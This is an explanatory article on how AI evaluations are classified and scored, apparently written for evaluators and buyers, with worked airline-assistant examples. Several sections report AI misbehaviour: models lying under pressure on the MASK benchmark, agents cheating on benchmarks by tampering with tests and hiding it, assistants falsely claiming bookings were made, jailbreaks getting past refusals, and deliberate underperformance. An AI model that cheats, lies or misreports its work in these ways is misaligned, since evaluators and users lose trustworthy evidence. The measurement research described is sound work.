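# Classifying AI evaluations: capability or behaviour, scored with or without a reference answer, fixed or changing

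## What an AI evaluation consists of and how evaluations are sorted

An AI evaluation puts an AI system through tasks or situations and scores what the system does, to support a claim about it. The claim may be that one model writes better code than another, or that a chatbot rarely insults customers. Developers run evaluations while building a system and before releasing it, buyers use the results to choose a product, and regulators increasingly require evaluations. A benchmark is a standardised evaluation that people reuse to compare systems.

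The field's vocabulary is loose. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators who ask whether a system is safe to release and companies who ask whether it can take over a task both speak of "capability evaluations". The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for finding risks. An evaluation's name is therefore a poor guide to what its score means, and it helps to look at its parts instead.

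### The parts of an evaluation

Suppose an airline writes 40 requests to test whether an AI assistant can rebook passengers after a cancellation. Each request is an item, meaning one question, task or scenario within the evaluation.

The system tested is a language model plus the software that lets it search for flights and write to the reservations database. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic, points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together.

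The procedure, or protocol, sets the instructions, time limit and number of attempts for the items. Language models' outputs vary between runs, so the airline gives the assistant each request three times and calls each attempt a trial. After each trial, the scorer, here a short program, checks the database for a seat on a permitted flight. That end state is a reference answer, which is a correct answer or checkable end state that the testers fix independently of the system's output. The last part of the evaluation is the summary number. The assistant succeeds in 90 of the 120 trials, so the airline reports 75%.

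*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) represents an evaluation as a pair (D, μ), where D is a distribution of test situations and μ is a function that turns the system's behaviour under D into a real number. For the airline, D consists of the requests and the conditions of the run, and μ consists of the database check and the averaging. The pair does not specify the claim, that is, whether the airline takes 75% as the best the assistant can do or as the way it usually performs.

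### Same items, different numbers

If the airline removes the booking tool, the score falls to zero, even though the model and the 40 requests are the same. Real effects are smaller but still large. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Why benchmarking is hard* that changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. One standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models. Measuring the most a model can do requires the best product built around it. This involves elicitation, which means using prompting, tools, training or repeated attempts to bring out a system's best performance.

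The test procedure also affects scores, sometimes unintentionally. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model, with one harness, on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and changes in the success rate stayed within noise. Beyond that point, the agent began to solve tasks in ways that tighter limits had ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Tight limits favour agents that write lean code and loose limits favour those that rely on heavy tools, so the same benchmark tests somewhat different skills depending on the limit.

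Changing an evaluation's settings does not always have a visible effect on the score. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the sampling settings for one model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant. An earlier gap on the same benchmark is harder to attribute to chance. The developer of Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported 65% in 2024, while Epoch AI got a mean of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI suspects that different settings explain the gap, but it cannot say which ones because those who run benchmarks often don't report the prompt they used.

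The airline could get a different result by changing only the scorer. In 12 of the 30 failed trials, say, the assistant told the passenger that the new flight was booked when the database held no reservation. A judge (a person or AI model that scores outputs) who reads only the conversation might count those 12 as successes and report 102 out of 120, or 85%. A strict check can make the opposite mistake and fail a good solution. Anthropic describes a flight-booking item on which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The model failed the item as written, although its solution was better for the customer.

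The summary can change the picture most of all, with every trial and every score left as it was. Two common summaries are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. If each request has a 75% chance of success on each independent trial, then

- pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%
- pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42%

Pass@3 suits a programmer who can try three solutions and keep the one that works, while pass^3 is closer to what an airline needs. Neither can be calculated from the average alone. If the assistant always handled 30 of the requests and always failed the other 10, the average would still be 75%, but pass@3 and pass^3 would also both be 75%.

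*New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes two ways to read the 75%. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the items in the test. Generalized accuracy is performance across the larger population of similar items, and its margin of error is wider because the 40 requests are only a sample. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Neither measure establishes the test's construct validity, which is the degree to which it measures the property its makers say it measures, in this case skill at rebooking.

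### Three questions for sorting evaluations

A reader rarely has time to inspect every setting. Three questions pick out the choices that do most to decide which claims a score can support:

1. Does the evaluation measure what a system can do, or what it tends to do?
2. Does the scorer compare the output with a reference answer, or use some other standard?
3. Does the test stay fixed, or does it change?

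A capability is what a system can do when it is well prompted, well equipped and trying. Behaviour, which the literature also calls propensity, is what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. For an airline's assistant, a capability evaluation could test whether it can find the cheapest seat, while a behaviour evaluation could test whether it offers that seat when a more expensive one would earn the airline more.

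To tell whether an evaluation is scored with reference answers, it helps to ask when people make their judgements. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an annotator, who labels the items with correct answers before the test, from an evaluator, who assesses the outputs afterwards. The annotator's labels can serve as reference answers. Evaluators often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria for grading an open-ended output.

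The third question has more than two answers.

| Kind of test | What changes | The airline's version |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed (static) | Nothing: every system gets the same items, and they stay the same over time | The same 40 requests for every assistant |
| Refreshed | Testers replace items on a schedule, usually with material newer than the systems tested | Requests from last month's cancellations |
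| Generated | Templates, rules or a model produce new items at each run | A program draws new names, dates and routes |
| Adaptive | The next item depends on how the system answered earlier ones | A harder request after each success |
| Interactive | The environment, user or examiner responds within a single item | A simulated passenger who replies and changes plans |

Testers move away from fixed items for two main reasons. One is contamination, where the items, or close copies of them, were in the system's training data. The other is saturation, where the best systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

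An evaluation can be of more than one kind. For example, a test made of forty unchanging requests with a simulated passenger has fixed items but is interactive within each item. Papers also define the kinds differently. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* counts an evaluation as static whenever D does not depend on the system tested, which would cover refreshed tests and many generated ones. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) counts both of those as dynamic. It also classes MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation questions, as dynamic, describing it as a continuous arena with periodic updates. If the 80 questions stay the same and only the ranking changes, MT-Bench is a fixed test by the definitions in the table.

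### Where the questions come from

The second and third questions follow two dimensions in the survey by Burden and colleagues, who annotated more than 125 papers on AI evaluation. They define evaluation as the study of what AI systems do and how they affect society, and leave out studies of a system's inner workings.

Their protocol dimension has four values. A fixed protocol uses a set of tasks defined by their initial inputs, even if events unfold differently for each system. Procedural generation creates new tasks for each system from a predefined distribution. An adaptive protocol selects or creates tasks according to the system's earlier results. In an interactive protocol, humans steer the test in real time. This is narrower than the definition in the table above because a simulated passenger would not qualify.

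Their reference dimension also has four values:

- objective, such as a known correct answer;
- a rubric, which a person or an AI scorer applies;
- subjective, meaning people's preferences or values, including those built into an automated scorer;
- no reference at all.

Only the first of these is a reference answer in the sense used here.

From these and other dimensions the survey arrives at six paradigms, or families of work with similar aims and methods.

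| Paradigm | Main aim | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Compare systems on standard tasks | 72 | 57% |
| Exploratory | Test a hypothesis about how a system behaves | 18 | 14% |
| Construct-oriented | Measure an underlying trait, often with methods from psychology | 15 | 12% |
| Evals | Find unsafe behaviour or dangerous capabilities | 13 | 10% |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | Give assurance or guarantees of reliable operation | 10 | 7.9% |
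| Real-world impact | Measure effects on people who use the system | 4 | 3.2% |

The counts add up to 132 because a few papers belong to more than one paradigm. Burden and colleagues looked for works that differed from one another, concentrating on the last five years and adding older ones that are still in use. They warn that benchmarking may be overrepresented and that raters can disagree about where a paper belongs. The sample also leaves out tests that companies run and never publish. It is good evidence that all six families exist and that some methods tend to occur together, but weak evidence of how common each family is in practice.

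The first question, whether an evaluation measures capability or behaviour, does not come from the survey. The survey's nearest dimension, called the indicator, lists performance, safety and "behavioural features" such as preferences and tendencies side by side. It sorts evaluations by subject, not by whether the testers tried to get the best out of the system. The line between capability and propensity is clearer in work on safety testing, including a list of 24 dimensions that a research project on alignment evaluations drew up in early 2024. The researchers released the list unfinished, said they were not especially satisfied with its quality, and did not plan to continue it, so it is best used as a checklist. It has several entries that the survey lacks, including how hard the testers worked on elicitation, whether the correct answers existed before the test began, whether a leak of the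 items would spoil the result, and how a deceptive model could distort it.

Governments have a list of their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is a July 2026 guide from a body that brings together nine countries and the European Union. It deals with automated evaluations, mostly of capability, and names two formats: multiple-choice and open-ended. It then names six types that it leaves aside:

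- safeguard or red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weak points;
- agentic evaluations, of systems that use tools and carry out long tasks;
- expert capability assessment, for specialised professional work;
- propensity evaluations;
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a system helps a person compared with, say, an internet search;
- open-world evaluations, which the guide describes only as an emerging field.

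This works better as a statement of scope than as a classification, because the types overlap. "Multiple-choice" describes the form of the answer, "agentic" describes the kind of system, and "propensity" describes the property measured. A single test can be both agentic and a propensity evaluation, for example if it measures whether an agent with access to a company's email tends to read private messages. Classifying evaluations by one feature at a time avoids this overlap.

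### Why the questions are separate

The answer to one of the three questions does not determine the answers to the other two. If the third question is simplified to fixed or changing, there are eight possible combinations, and the airline could build a test for each.

| Measures | Scored against | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Reference answer | Fixed | 40 set rebooking requests; a program checks the database |
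| Capability | Reference answer | Changing | Newly generated requests; a program works out the permitted flights |
| Capability | Other standard | Fixed | 40 set complaints; a judge grades the assistant's best replies by rubric |
| Capability | Other standard | Changing | The same grading, with new complaints each month |
| Behaviour | Reference answer | Fixed | 40 set pleas for a forbidden refund; the database shows whether the assistant paid |
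| Behaviour | Reference answer | Changing | The same check, with a simulated passenger who presses harder after each refusal |
| Behaviour | Other standard | Fixed | 40 set angry messages; a judge rates the courtesy of the usual reply |
| Behaviour | Other standard | Changing | A tester improvises to provoke rudeness and judges the result |

The first and last rows are the familiar ones. In the survey by Burden and colleagues, benchmarking typically has a fixed protocol and an objective reference, while the evals paradigm typically has an interactive protocol and subjective judgement. Capability tests can still be scored without an answer key, however, and behaviour tests need not be improvised. For example, the survey includes the model-written evaluations of Perez and colleagues (2022), who used language models to write a large standard set of questions for a safety purpose. The survey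 counts papers by paradigm rather than by the eight combinations, so any estimate of how rare the middle rows are is partly guesswork. Cost probably explains some of the gaps, since a tester who wants new open-ended items every month must also pay for new judging.

A single evaluation can fall into more than one row. For example, Anthropic describes a customer-support test in which a program checks that the refund went through and a model judges whether the agent showed empathy. It is safest to classify each score separately. If the airline's assistant gets 75% on the database check and 85% for courtesy, an overall mark of 80% doesn't measure either one.

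## Deciding whether an evaluation measures capability or behaviour

Tests on the same topic can measure either capability or behaviour. *Evaluated Properties*, a chapter of the online textbook AI Safety Atlas, lists deception as both a capability and a propensity. The capability is skill at constructing believable falsehoods and keeping track of what to hide, and the propensity is a tendency to mislead. To tell which one a "deception evaluation" measures, the reader has to look at what makes its score go up or down.

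### Demands and incentives

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities and propensities as dispositions, meaning stable properties that show only under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands in the cupboard, because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. A system's capability shows in how its success varies with the demands of a task (the features that make the task harder), while its propensity shows in how its behaviour varies with incentives (the features that give it a reason to act one way or another).

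Capability and behaviour have the same mathematical form, p(v | π, θ), which is the probability that a system with lasting properties θ shows behaviour v in situation π. To estimate it, testers keep the system the same, change π in steps and count how often v occurs.

For arithmetic, v is a correct final answer, and π covers the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. The result is a curve, and a tester might report the largest number of steps at which the system still nearly always succeeds. For honesty under pressure, π covers how well the user justifies the request, how urgent it seems and whether anyone appears to be monitoring. None of these makes an honest answer harder to produce. The paper's honesty example doesn't quite test honesty, because it counts instances of disallowed advice, which is closer to rule-breaking than to lying.

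Take the airline's assistant again, and let v be that it offers the passenger the cheapest permitted seat. The airline runs 100 requests under each of four conditions (the figures are invented):

| Route | Airline earns the same on every seat | Airline earns more on expensive seats |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | 96 | 60 |
| Two connections | 72 | 45 |

Only the difficulty changes down each column, so the drop from 96 to 72 is evidence about capability. The drop from 96 to 60 is evidence about behaviour, because only the incentive changes across each row. A tester who had only the score of 45 could not tell whether capability or behaviour explained the 55 failures.

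Most published evaluations don't systematically vary demands or incentives. Voudouris and colleagues conclude that benchmark averages and red-team results don't measure dispositions at all. Their standard is demanding, but to classify a test it is usually enough to ask what change would turn its failures into successes. The score mainly reflects capability if the system would need more skill, knowledge or better tools, and behaviour if it would only need a different reason to act.

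An evaluator can also test this with little effort by adding a sentence to the prompt that asks for the desired conduct and running the same items again. A large change in the results suggests that the evaluation measures behaviour, as long as the added sentence doesn't help with the task itself. No change is ambiguous, because the system may be unable to comply or may have a tendency that instructions don't shift.

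### A rival criterion

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes capabilities from propensities by how they affect the chance of success. In its account, more capability never lowers that chance, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. Success requires the propensity to lie within an "ideal band", and the paper's formula gives this band a lower and an upper limit for each item.

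One of their examples is a system that prefers red objects and must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. A system can also choose wrongly because it has too little risk aversion and accepts bad bets, or too much and turns down good ones.

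The two papers share an author, José Hernández-Orallo, and Voudouris and colleagues accept that propensities may be two-sided. The criteria agree on arithmetic and on risk aversion. They come apart in cases like these:

- **Conduct that can fail in only one direction.** Suppose every item checks whether the assistant invents a booking confirmation. More honesty always helps, so by shape this looks like a capability. In the model of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, a band with no upper limit does in fact turn into the standard capability curve. By the incentive criterion it is still behaviour.
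- **Habits that no incentive drives.** An assistant may write 400 words whatever the passenger asks. Replies can be too long or too short, so by shape this is a propensity. If the habit varies with neither demands nor incentives, it fits neither of the definitions of Voudouris and colleagues, though they allow that there may be further kinds of disposition.
- **Skill that lowers the score.** The Claude model that found a loophole in an airline's policy failed its item because it was resourceful. By shape the item does not measure a pure capability. By the demand criterion it does, but with a faulty scorer.

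The incentive criterion is better for classifying a test because it counts one-sided honesty tests as behaviour tests, as most readers would expect. The shape criterion is more useful for checking whether a behaviour test is complete. If the airline tests only pleas for forbidden refunds, an assistant that refuses every refund gets full marks, so the airline also needs items where the passenger is owed a refund.

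### Words that mislead

In software engineering, "behavioural testing", also called black-box testing, means checking a program's inputs and outputs without examining its code. In that sense, a mathematics exam for a language model is a behavioural test, though it measures capability. *Evaluated Properties* treats the choice between black-box methods and methods that examine a model's internals as separate from the property being tested, and black-box methods can test either capability or behaviour.

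People use "capability evaluation" for different questions, which need different evidence. A company that wants to automate its rebooking desk needs to know what the assistant achieves with the prompts and tools its staff will use. A regulator worried about misuse needs an upper bound on what the assistant can do, which requires the strongest elicitation the testers can manage. Which properties the term covers is also unsettled. Carro and colleagues cite a definition that includes planned, unplanned, emerging and dangerous capabilities, and they use the term broadly but exclude studies of real-world impact.

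A score is not itself a capability. It records a performance, under particular conditions, and the capability is an inference from it.

### Refusing or being unable

On a test that counts hateful outputs, a chatbot that refuses to write hateful text scores the same as one that can't write it. *Evaluated Properties* gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, which usually refused such requests but could produce the content after a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training. The jailbreak didn't add any writing skill, so the models already had the capability and their refusals were behaviour.

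Failed jailbreaks are weaker evidence about capability than successful ones, because the system may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right prompt. For tasks too dangerous to try, Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating from the results. They concede that the main scientific difficulty is finding features that the harmless and dangerous tasks share.

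The airline can do this easily. Suppose the assistant carries out none of 40 forbidden changes of passenger name, but 38 of 40 permitted spelling corrections that require the same database steps. The zero is then almost certainly a refusal. Had it managed only two of the corrections, the zero would say very little about its respect for the rules. (A system could also fail on purpose, which complicates any measurement of capability.)

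### Guessing or abstaining

A model may give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one or because it is willing to guess. *Calling the AI bluff*, a test published in September 2026 by Earn Honest Dollar, an online marketplace for AI services, comes close to separating these causes. In the test, 16 models had to extract details from web pages that lacked them but contained a decoy, such as an old price in place of the current one. Adding the sentence "Do not guess" to the prompt cut the share of missing fields that the models made up from 70.7% to 20.2%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of made-up answers on 36 pages fell from 30 to 6.

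The pages were no easier to read in the second condition, so most of the inventions came from a tendency to fill gaps. The remaining 20.2% could be guesses or misreadings of the decoy. The test was small, with one run per model, so it can't rank models that scored close together, but the overall drop is far larger than the noise.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues approached the issue by training a classifier to predict which questions each of ten models would get right. They used 360 questions, each with a passage, and half of the passages did not contain the answer. The prompts pushed the models towards caution, towards overconfidence or neither way. The researchers scored the classifier on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It averaged between 0.67 and 0.69 when it used 18 kinds of capability demand. Adding information about how much overconfidence or caution each question could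 tolerate raised the score by a little under 0.02.

On six existing benchmarks, adding information about propensities improved predictions by 0.019 for benchmarks that the classifier had not seen, and by a negligible 0.0015 otherwise. The tendency to guess therefore matters, but most of the classifier's predictive power came from the demands of the items.

"I don't know" answers can make a results table hard to interpret. Suppose system A answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong, while system B gets 55 right and 5 wrong and declines the other 40. A has higher accuracy, but B might be able to answer more of the questions correctly, because nobody has seen what it would have answered on the other 40. Testers can compare knowledge by requiring an answer to every question, but they should report wrong answers and abstentions separately when comparing behaviour.

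### Being accurate or being honest

A system can say something false because it is mistaken or because it is lying. *Evaluated Properties* describes truthfulness as a mixture of knowledge and honesty, so a system may become more truthful only because it knows more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built to separate knowledge from honesty.

MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each is built around a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The procedure has three steps:

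1. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some goal, such as writing a press statement for a client. Separate neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, with two further indirect questions if the proposition is a yes-or-no matter.
2. A judge model converts each response into a value for the proposition. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
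3. A program compares the values. A statement under pressure that contradicts the belief is a lie. A belief that contradicts the facts is an inaccuracy.

Honesty is therefore scored against the model's own neutral answer, and accuracy against the world. Results for four of the 30 models show why both are needed:

| Model | Lied | Honest | Evaded or had no belief | Accurate belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
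| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 14.2% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 21.8% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 47.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.1% | 13.9% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had similar accuracy but very different rates of lying. The small Llama model lied least of the four, but it was not the most honest. In almost three-quarters of cases, it either evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict, and MASK counts neither as a lie.

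This affects the best-known finding, which is that across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 87.3%, where 100% would mean identical rankings) while honesty fell (−59.9%). Honesty fell partly because small models have fewer beliefs to lie about. The negative correlation weakened when the researchers excluded examples without a belief, and it disappeared in a stricter version that ran each pressure prompt ten times. In an online summary, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the team is confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

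Two checks support the measure. The automated pipeline's labels matched hand labels on 86.4% of 150 examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had lied, its replies matched the pipeline's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. An instruction to be honest also raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by about 12 points, as one would expect if the score reflects behaviour.

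One weakness is that some prompts ask the model to write disinformation for other people to read. A model that complies may be better described as obeying a dishonest user than as lying. The results are also from early 2025, and it is unclear whether the pattern still holds because developers have reported MASK scores for only a few newer models, according to *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a later blog post announcing a new run.

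### Solving a task or cheating on it

When an agent passes a coding task by tampering with the tests, the pass is poor evidence of whether it can write the code. *Evaluated Properties* mentions an agent built on OpenAI's o1 that cheated on a task in RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, so its real ability on that task was unknown.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured the effect of cheating on a cybersecurity benchmark by auditing 1,518 runs, which covered 22 models, 23 tasks and three versions of the prompt. In the runs with the ordinary prompt, models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task legitimately only 26.1% of the time. The 26.1% is the better evidence of capability, though it is probably too low, because some models that cheated could have solved the task honestly. The 15.4-point difference is evidence of behaviour. The strictest prompt, which listed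 forbidden conduct and threatened automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

Cheating is common, but its rate varies widely between models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that all five frontier models it tested on cyber tasks cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results for 25 scenarios designed to offer shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra took the shortcuts in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

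Capability affects the results even when an evaluation measures a behaviour such as cheating. A model that cannot do a task honestly has more to gain from a shortcut, so difficulty can itself be an incentive to cheat. A fair comparison of cheating rates would include tasks that every model can solve.

### Correlation with general capability as a check

A buyer who sees only a table of scores cannot rerun the items with different incentives, but can make a rougher check by comparing many models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

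The researchers collected models' scores on standard capability benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the single dimension along which the models differed most. For 26 chat models, this dimension accounted for 70.8% of the variation in scores, and the researchers used each model's position on it as its capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the results on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

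| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising AI | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
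| WMDP, biosecurity | Knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low and concluded that about half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability.

Small design choices could change the result. BBQ, a test of social bias, has one set of questions where the text settles the answer and another where it doesn't. The correlation was 76.8% for the first set, which largely tests reading comprehension, and −37.3% for the ambiguous set, where stereotyped guesses show up. The choice of metric also mattered. On the same benchmark, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy correlated with accuracy at 95.5% and 20.1%.

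This check cannot always separate capability tests from behaviour tests. Sycophancy and WMDP scores both correlate negatively with capability, but WMDP is a knowledge test on which lower accuracy counts as better, while sycophancy is a tendency that was stronger in more capable models. A high positive correlation is ambiguous too, because developers with large budgets may work harder on both capability and safety. The researchers also note that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing would have one too.

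The correlations also depend on which models are sampled. These were from the Llama 3 generation, and the results may be quite different for the systems of late 2026. A buyer considering a current benchmark should ask its developer for a correlation calculated on recent models. In 2025, MASK extended the approach to honesty, correlating its scores with training compute instead of a capability score.

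Ren, Basart and colleagues would object to much of this section. They noticed that scores on the benchmark of moral knowledge correlated with capability and scores on the two benchmarks of propensity did not, but they warned against relying on such distinctions without measurement. Their warning is fair when someone classifies a test by its description alone, but it applies less to an experiment that changes one system's incentives and records what the system does.

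### Tests that measure both

Most raw scores reflect both capability and behaviour, because a system needs some skill to misbehave and a capability test works only if the system cooperates. The two can still be separated. The experiments on guessing, lying and cheating all did this by changing the instructions, adding a second measurement or auditing the runs.

How far capability and behaviour need to be separated depends on the claim. If the airline wants to know only how often passengers will get the cheapest seat under its present commission scheme, the combined figure, such as 45 out of 100 on difficult routes, is the right one. If it wants to know what to fix, it needs the whole table. The commission removed three-eighths of the good offers on both kinds of route, so one figure describes its effect. If the loss had been much larger on difficult routes, the airline would have to report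 the effect separately for each kind.

"Mixed" is a legitimate classification when testers haven't varied the test conditions or checked anything else. This label means that the score describes performance under the conditions of the test, and that a claim about either capability or behaviour needs another measurement.

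## Measuring capability

To make a claim about capability alone, testers have to rule out every reason for failure except lack of ability. They can't do this completely, but they can come close. They define the skill, choose items that range from easy to hard, elicit the system's best performance, score the outputs, and infer the capability from the pattern of successes and failures.

### Defining the skill and choosing items

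"Can rebook passengers" is too vague to test. In its July 2026 guide, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to write a precise operational definition, to state what the test leaves out, and to measure any component skills separately. The airline might define the skill as moving a passenger, after a cancellation, to a flight that the fare rules permit, and state that the test leaves out group bookings. If it doesn't score reading the fare rules separately from writing to the database, it can't tell an assistant that understands the rules but writes dates in the wrong format from one that doesn't understand the rules.

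The items then need a suitable range of difficulty. If every assistant handles 95% of the requests, or only 5%, the airline can't compare them. The Network also recommends a validated baseline, such as the results of human staff, because a score of 10% might be poor on one test and impressive on another.

### Why success and failure count differently

If an assistant rebooks a passenger through two connections, it is capable of that task, unless it guessed, cheated or had seen the answer. An assistant that fails may still have the ability, because it might succeed on another attempt or with a different prompt or tools.

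Repeating the same attempt gives only limited evidence that a system cannot do something. If the assistant fails 30 independent trials of the same request, the airline can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 10%. That may be all the airline needs to know about a customer who tries once, but it doesn't rule out misuse by someone who can keep trying. A success rate of 2% gives a 98% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts. The 10% limit also applies only to the prompt and tools that the airline used. The strength of a claim that a system cannot do something therefore depends on how varied and determined the attempts were.

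### Eliciting the best performance

The International Network treats elicitation as a series of experiments. It warns that weak elicitation underestimates a system's capability, and that fitting the prompt too closely to the test items overestimates it. If the airline tries 20 prompts on the same 40 requests, and each prompt has a true success rate of 75%, luck alone will lift the best score to about 87%.

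To avoid this, the Network recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap. Testers use an exploratory set of two to five items to see how the system behaves. They try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final, reported run. They should not look at this last set while tuning. The Network calls tuning on the reported items one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

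With 40 requests, the airline could use 3 for exploration, 28 for tuning and 9 for the final run. Nine requests are too few for a precise result, because a score of about 75% would have a margin of error of nearly 30 percentage points. The Network notes that the percentages used for the split are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets usually matters more, so the airline would do best to write more requests.

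The guide's other recommendations cover how testers run the system and what they record:

- Refine the prompt, by hand or with a language model, to remove ambiguity and suit the format the system expects.
- Choose a level of reasoning effort (how much a model "thinks" before answering) that fits the purpose of the test, and report it.
- Run several trials per item, after a small run to catch errors.
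- Record which provider served the model, because providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities.
- State whether the model's safeguards were on, and describe any attempt to get around them.
- Keep a record of every setting tried, including the discarded ones, with the reasons for the final choice.
- Read transcripts of failed runs, which can reveal misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals.

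Every system should be scored the same way, but the prompts need not be identical. When testers want to find each system's best performance, using the same prompt for all of them can make the comparison less fair, because it may suit one model and confuse another. When testers want to predict performance in use, the Network advises them to keep the conditions close to real ones.

### The two-parameter logistic model

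Testers can't read a capability directly from a percentage, because the percentage also depends on how hard the items were. Item-response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, estimates the two separately. One of its standard formulas is the two-parameter logistic model:

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- P is the probability that the system succeeds on the item.
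- θ (theta) is the system's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as θ. When θ equals b, the system succeeds half the time.
- a is the item's discrimination, which determines how sharply the chance of success changes as ability moves past difficulty.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The two parameters in the name are those of the item, a and b. For a system with θ = 0, the formula gives these chances of success:

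| Item difficulty | a = 0.5 | a = 1.5 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = −1 (easy) | 62% | 82% | 95% |
| b = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| b = 1 (hard) | 38% | 18% | 5% |

The same system can have different expected scores on two tests, even if both have a = 1.5. If four-fifths of the items on one test are easy and one-fifth are hard, the system's expected score is 0.8 × 82% + 0.2 × 18%, or about 69%. If the other test reverses those proportions, the expected score is about 31%. A tester who knows the difficulty of the items would infer θ = 0 from either result.

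The model also explains why a test needs items the system fails. Suppose the hardest items have b = 2. A system with θ = 4 passes 95% of them and one with θ = 6 passes 99.8%, so both will probably score nine or ten on ten such items. If a system passes every item, the estimate of θ has no upper limit, because a higher value always fits the data better.

The formula assumes that skill is a single quantity and that guessing never helps, which may not hold on a real test. A system that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every θ and every b leaves all the probabilities the same, so a buyer can't interpret "θ = 0" until someone connects the scale to something familiar.

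### Estimating ability and difficulty from results

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to language models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), the full report behind the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. If the airline's assistant always handles the same 30 of the 40 requests, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%. Its generalized accuracy, on all such requests, could be anywhere from roughly 61% to 89%, because another 40 might include more or fewer of the ones it fails. Testing more requests would narrow that range, but running more trials on the same 40 would not.

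Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They analysed the results with generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and treat item difficulties as draws from a wider population. The estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower margins of error. The extra precision depends on more assumptions about the data, though the method gives testers some ways to check them.

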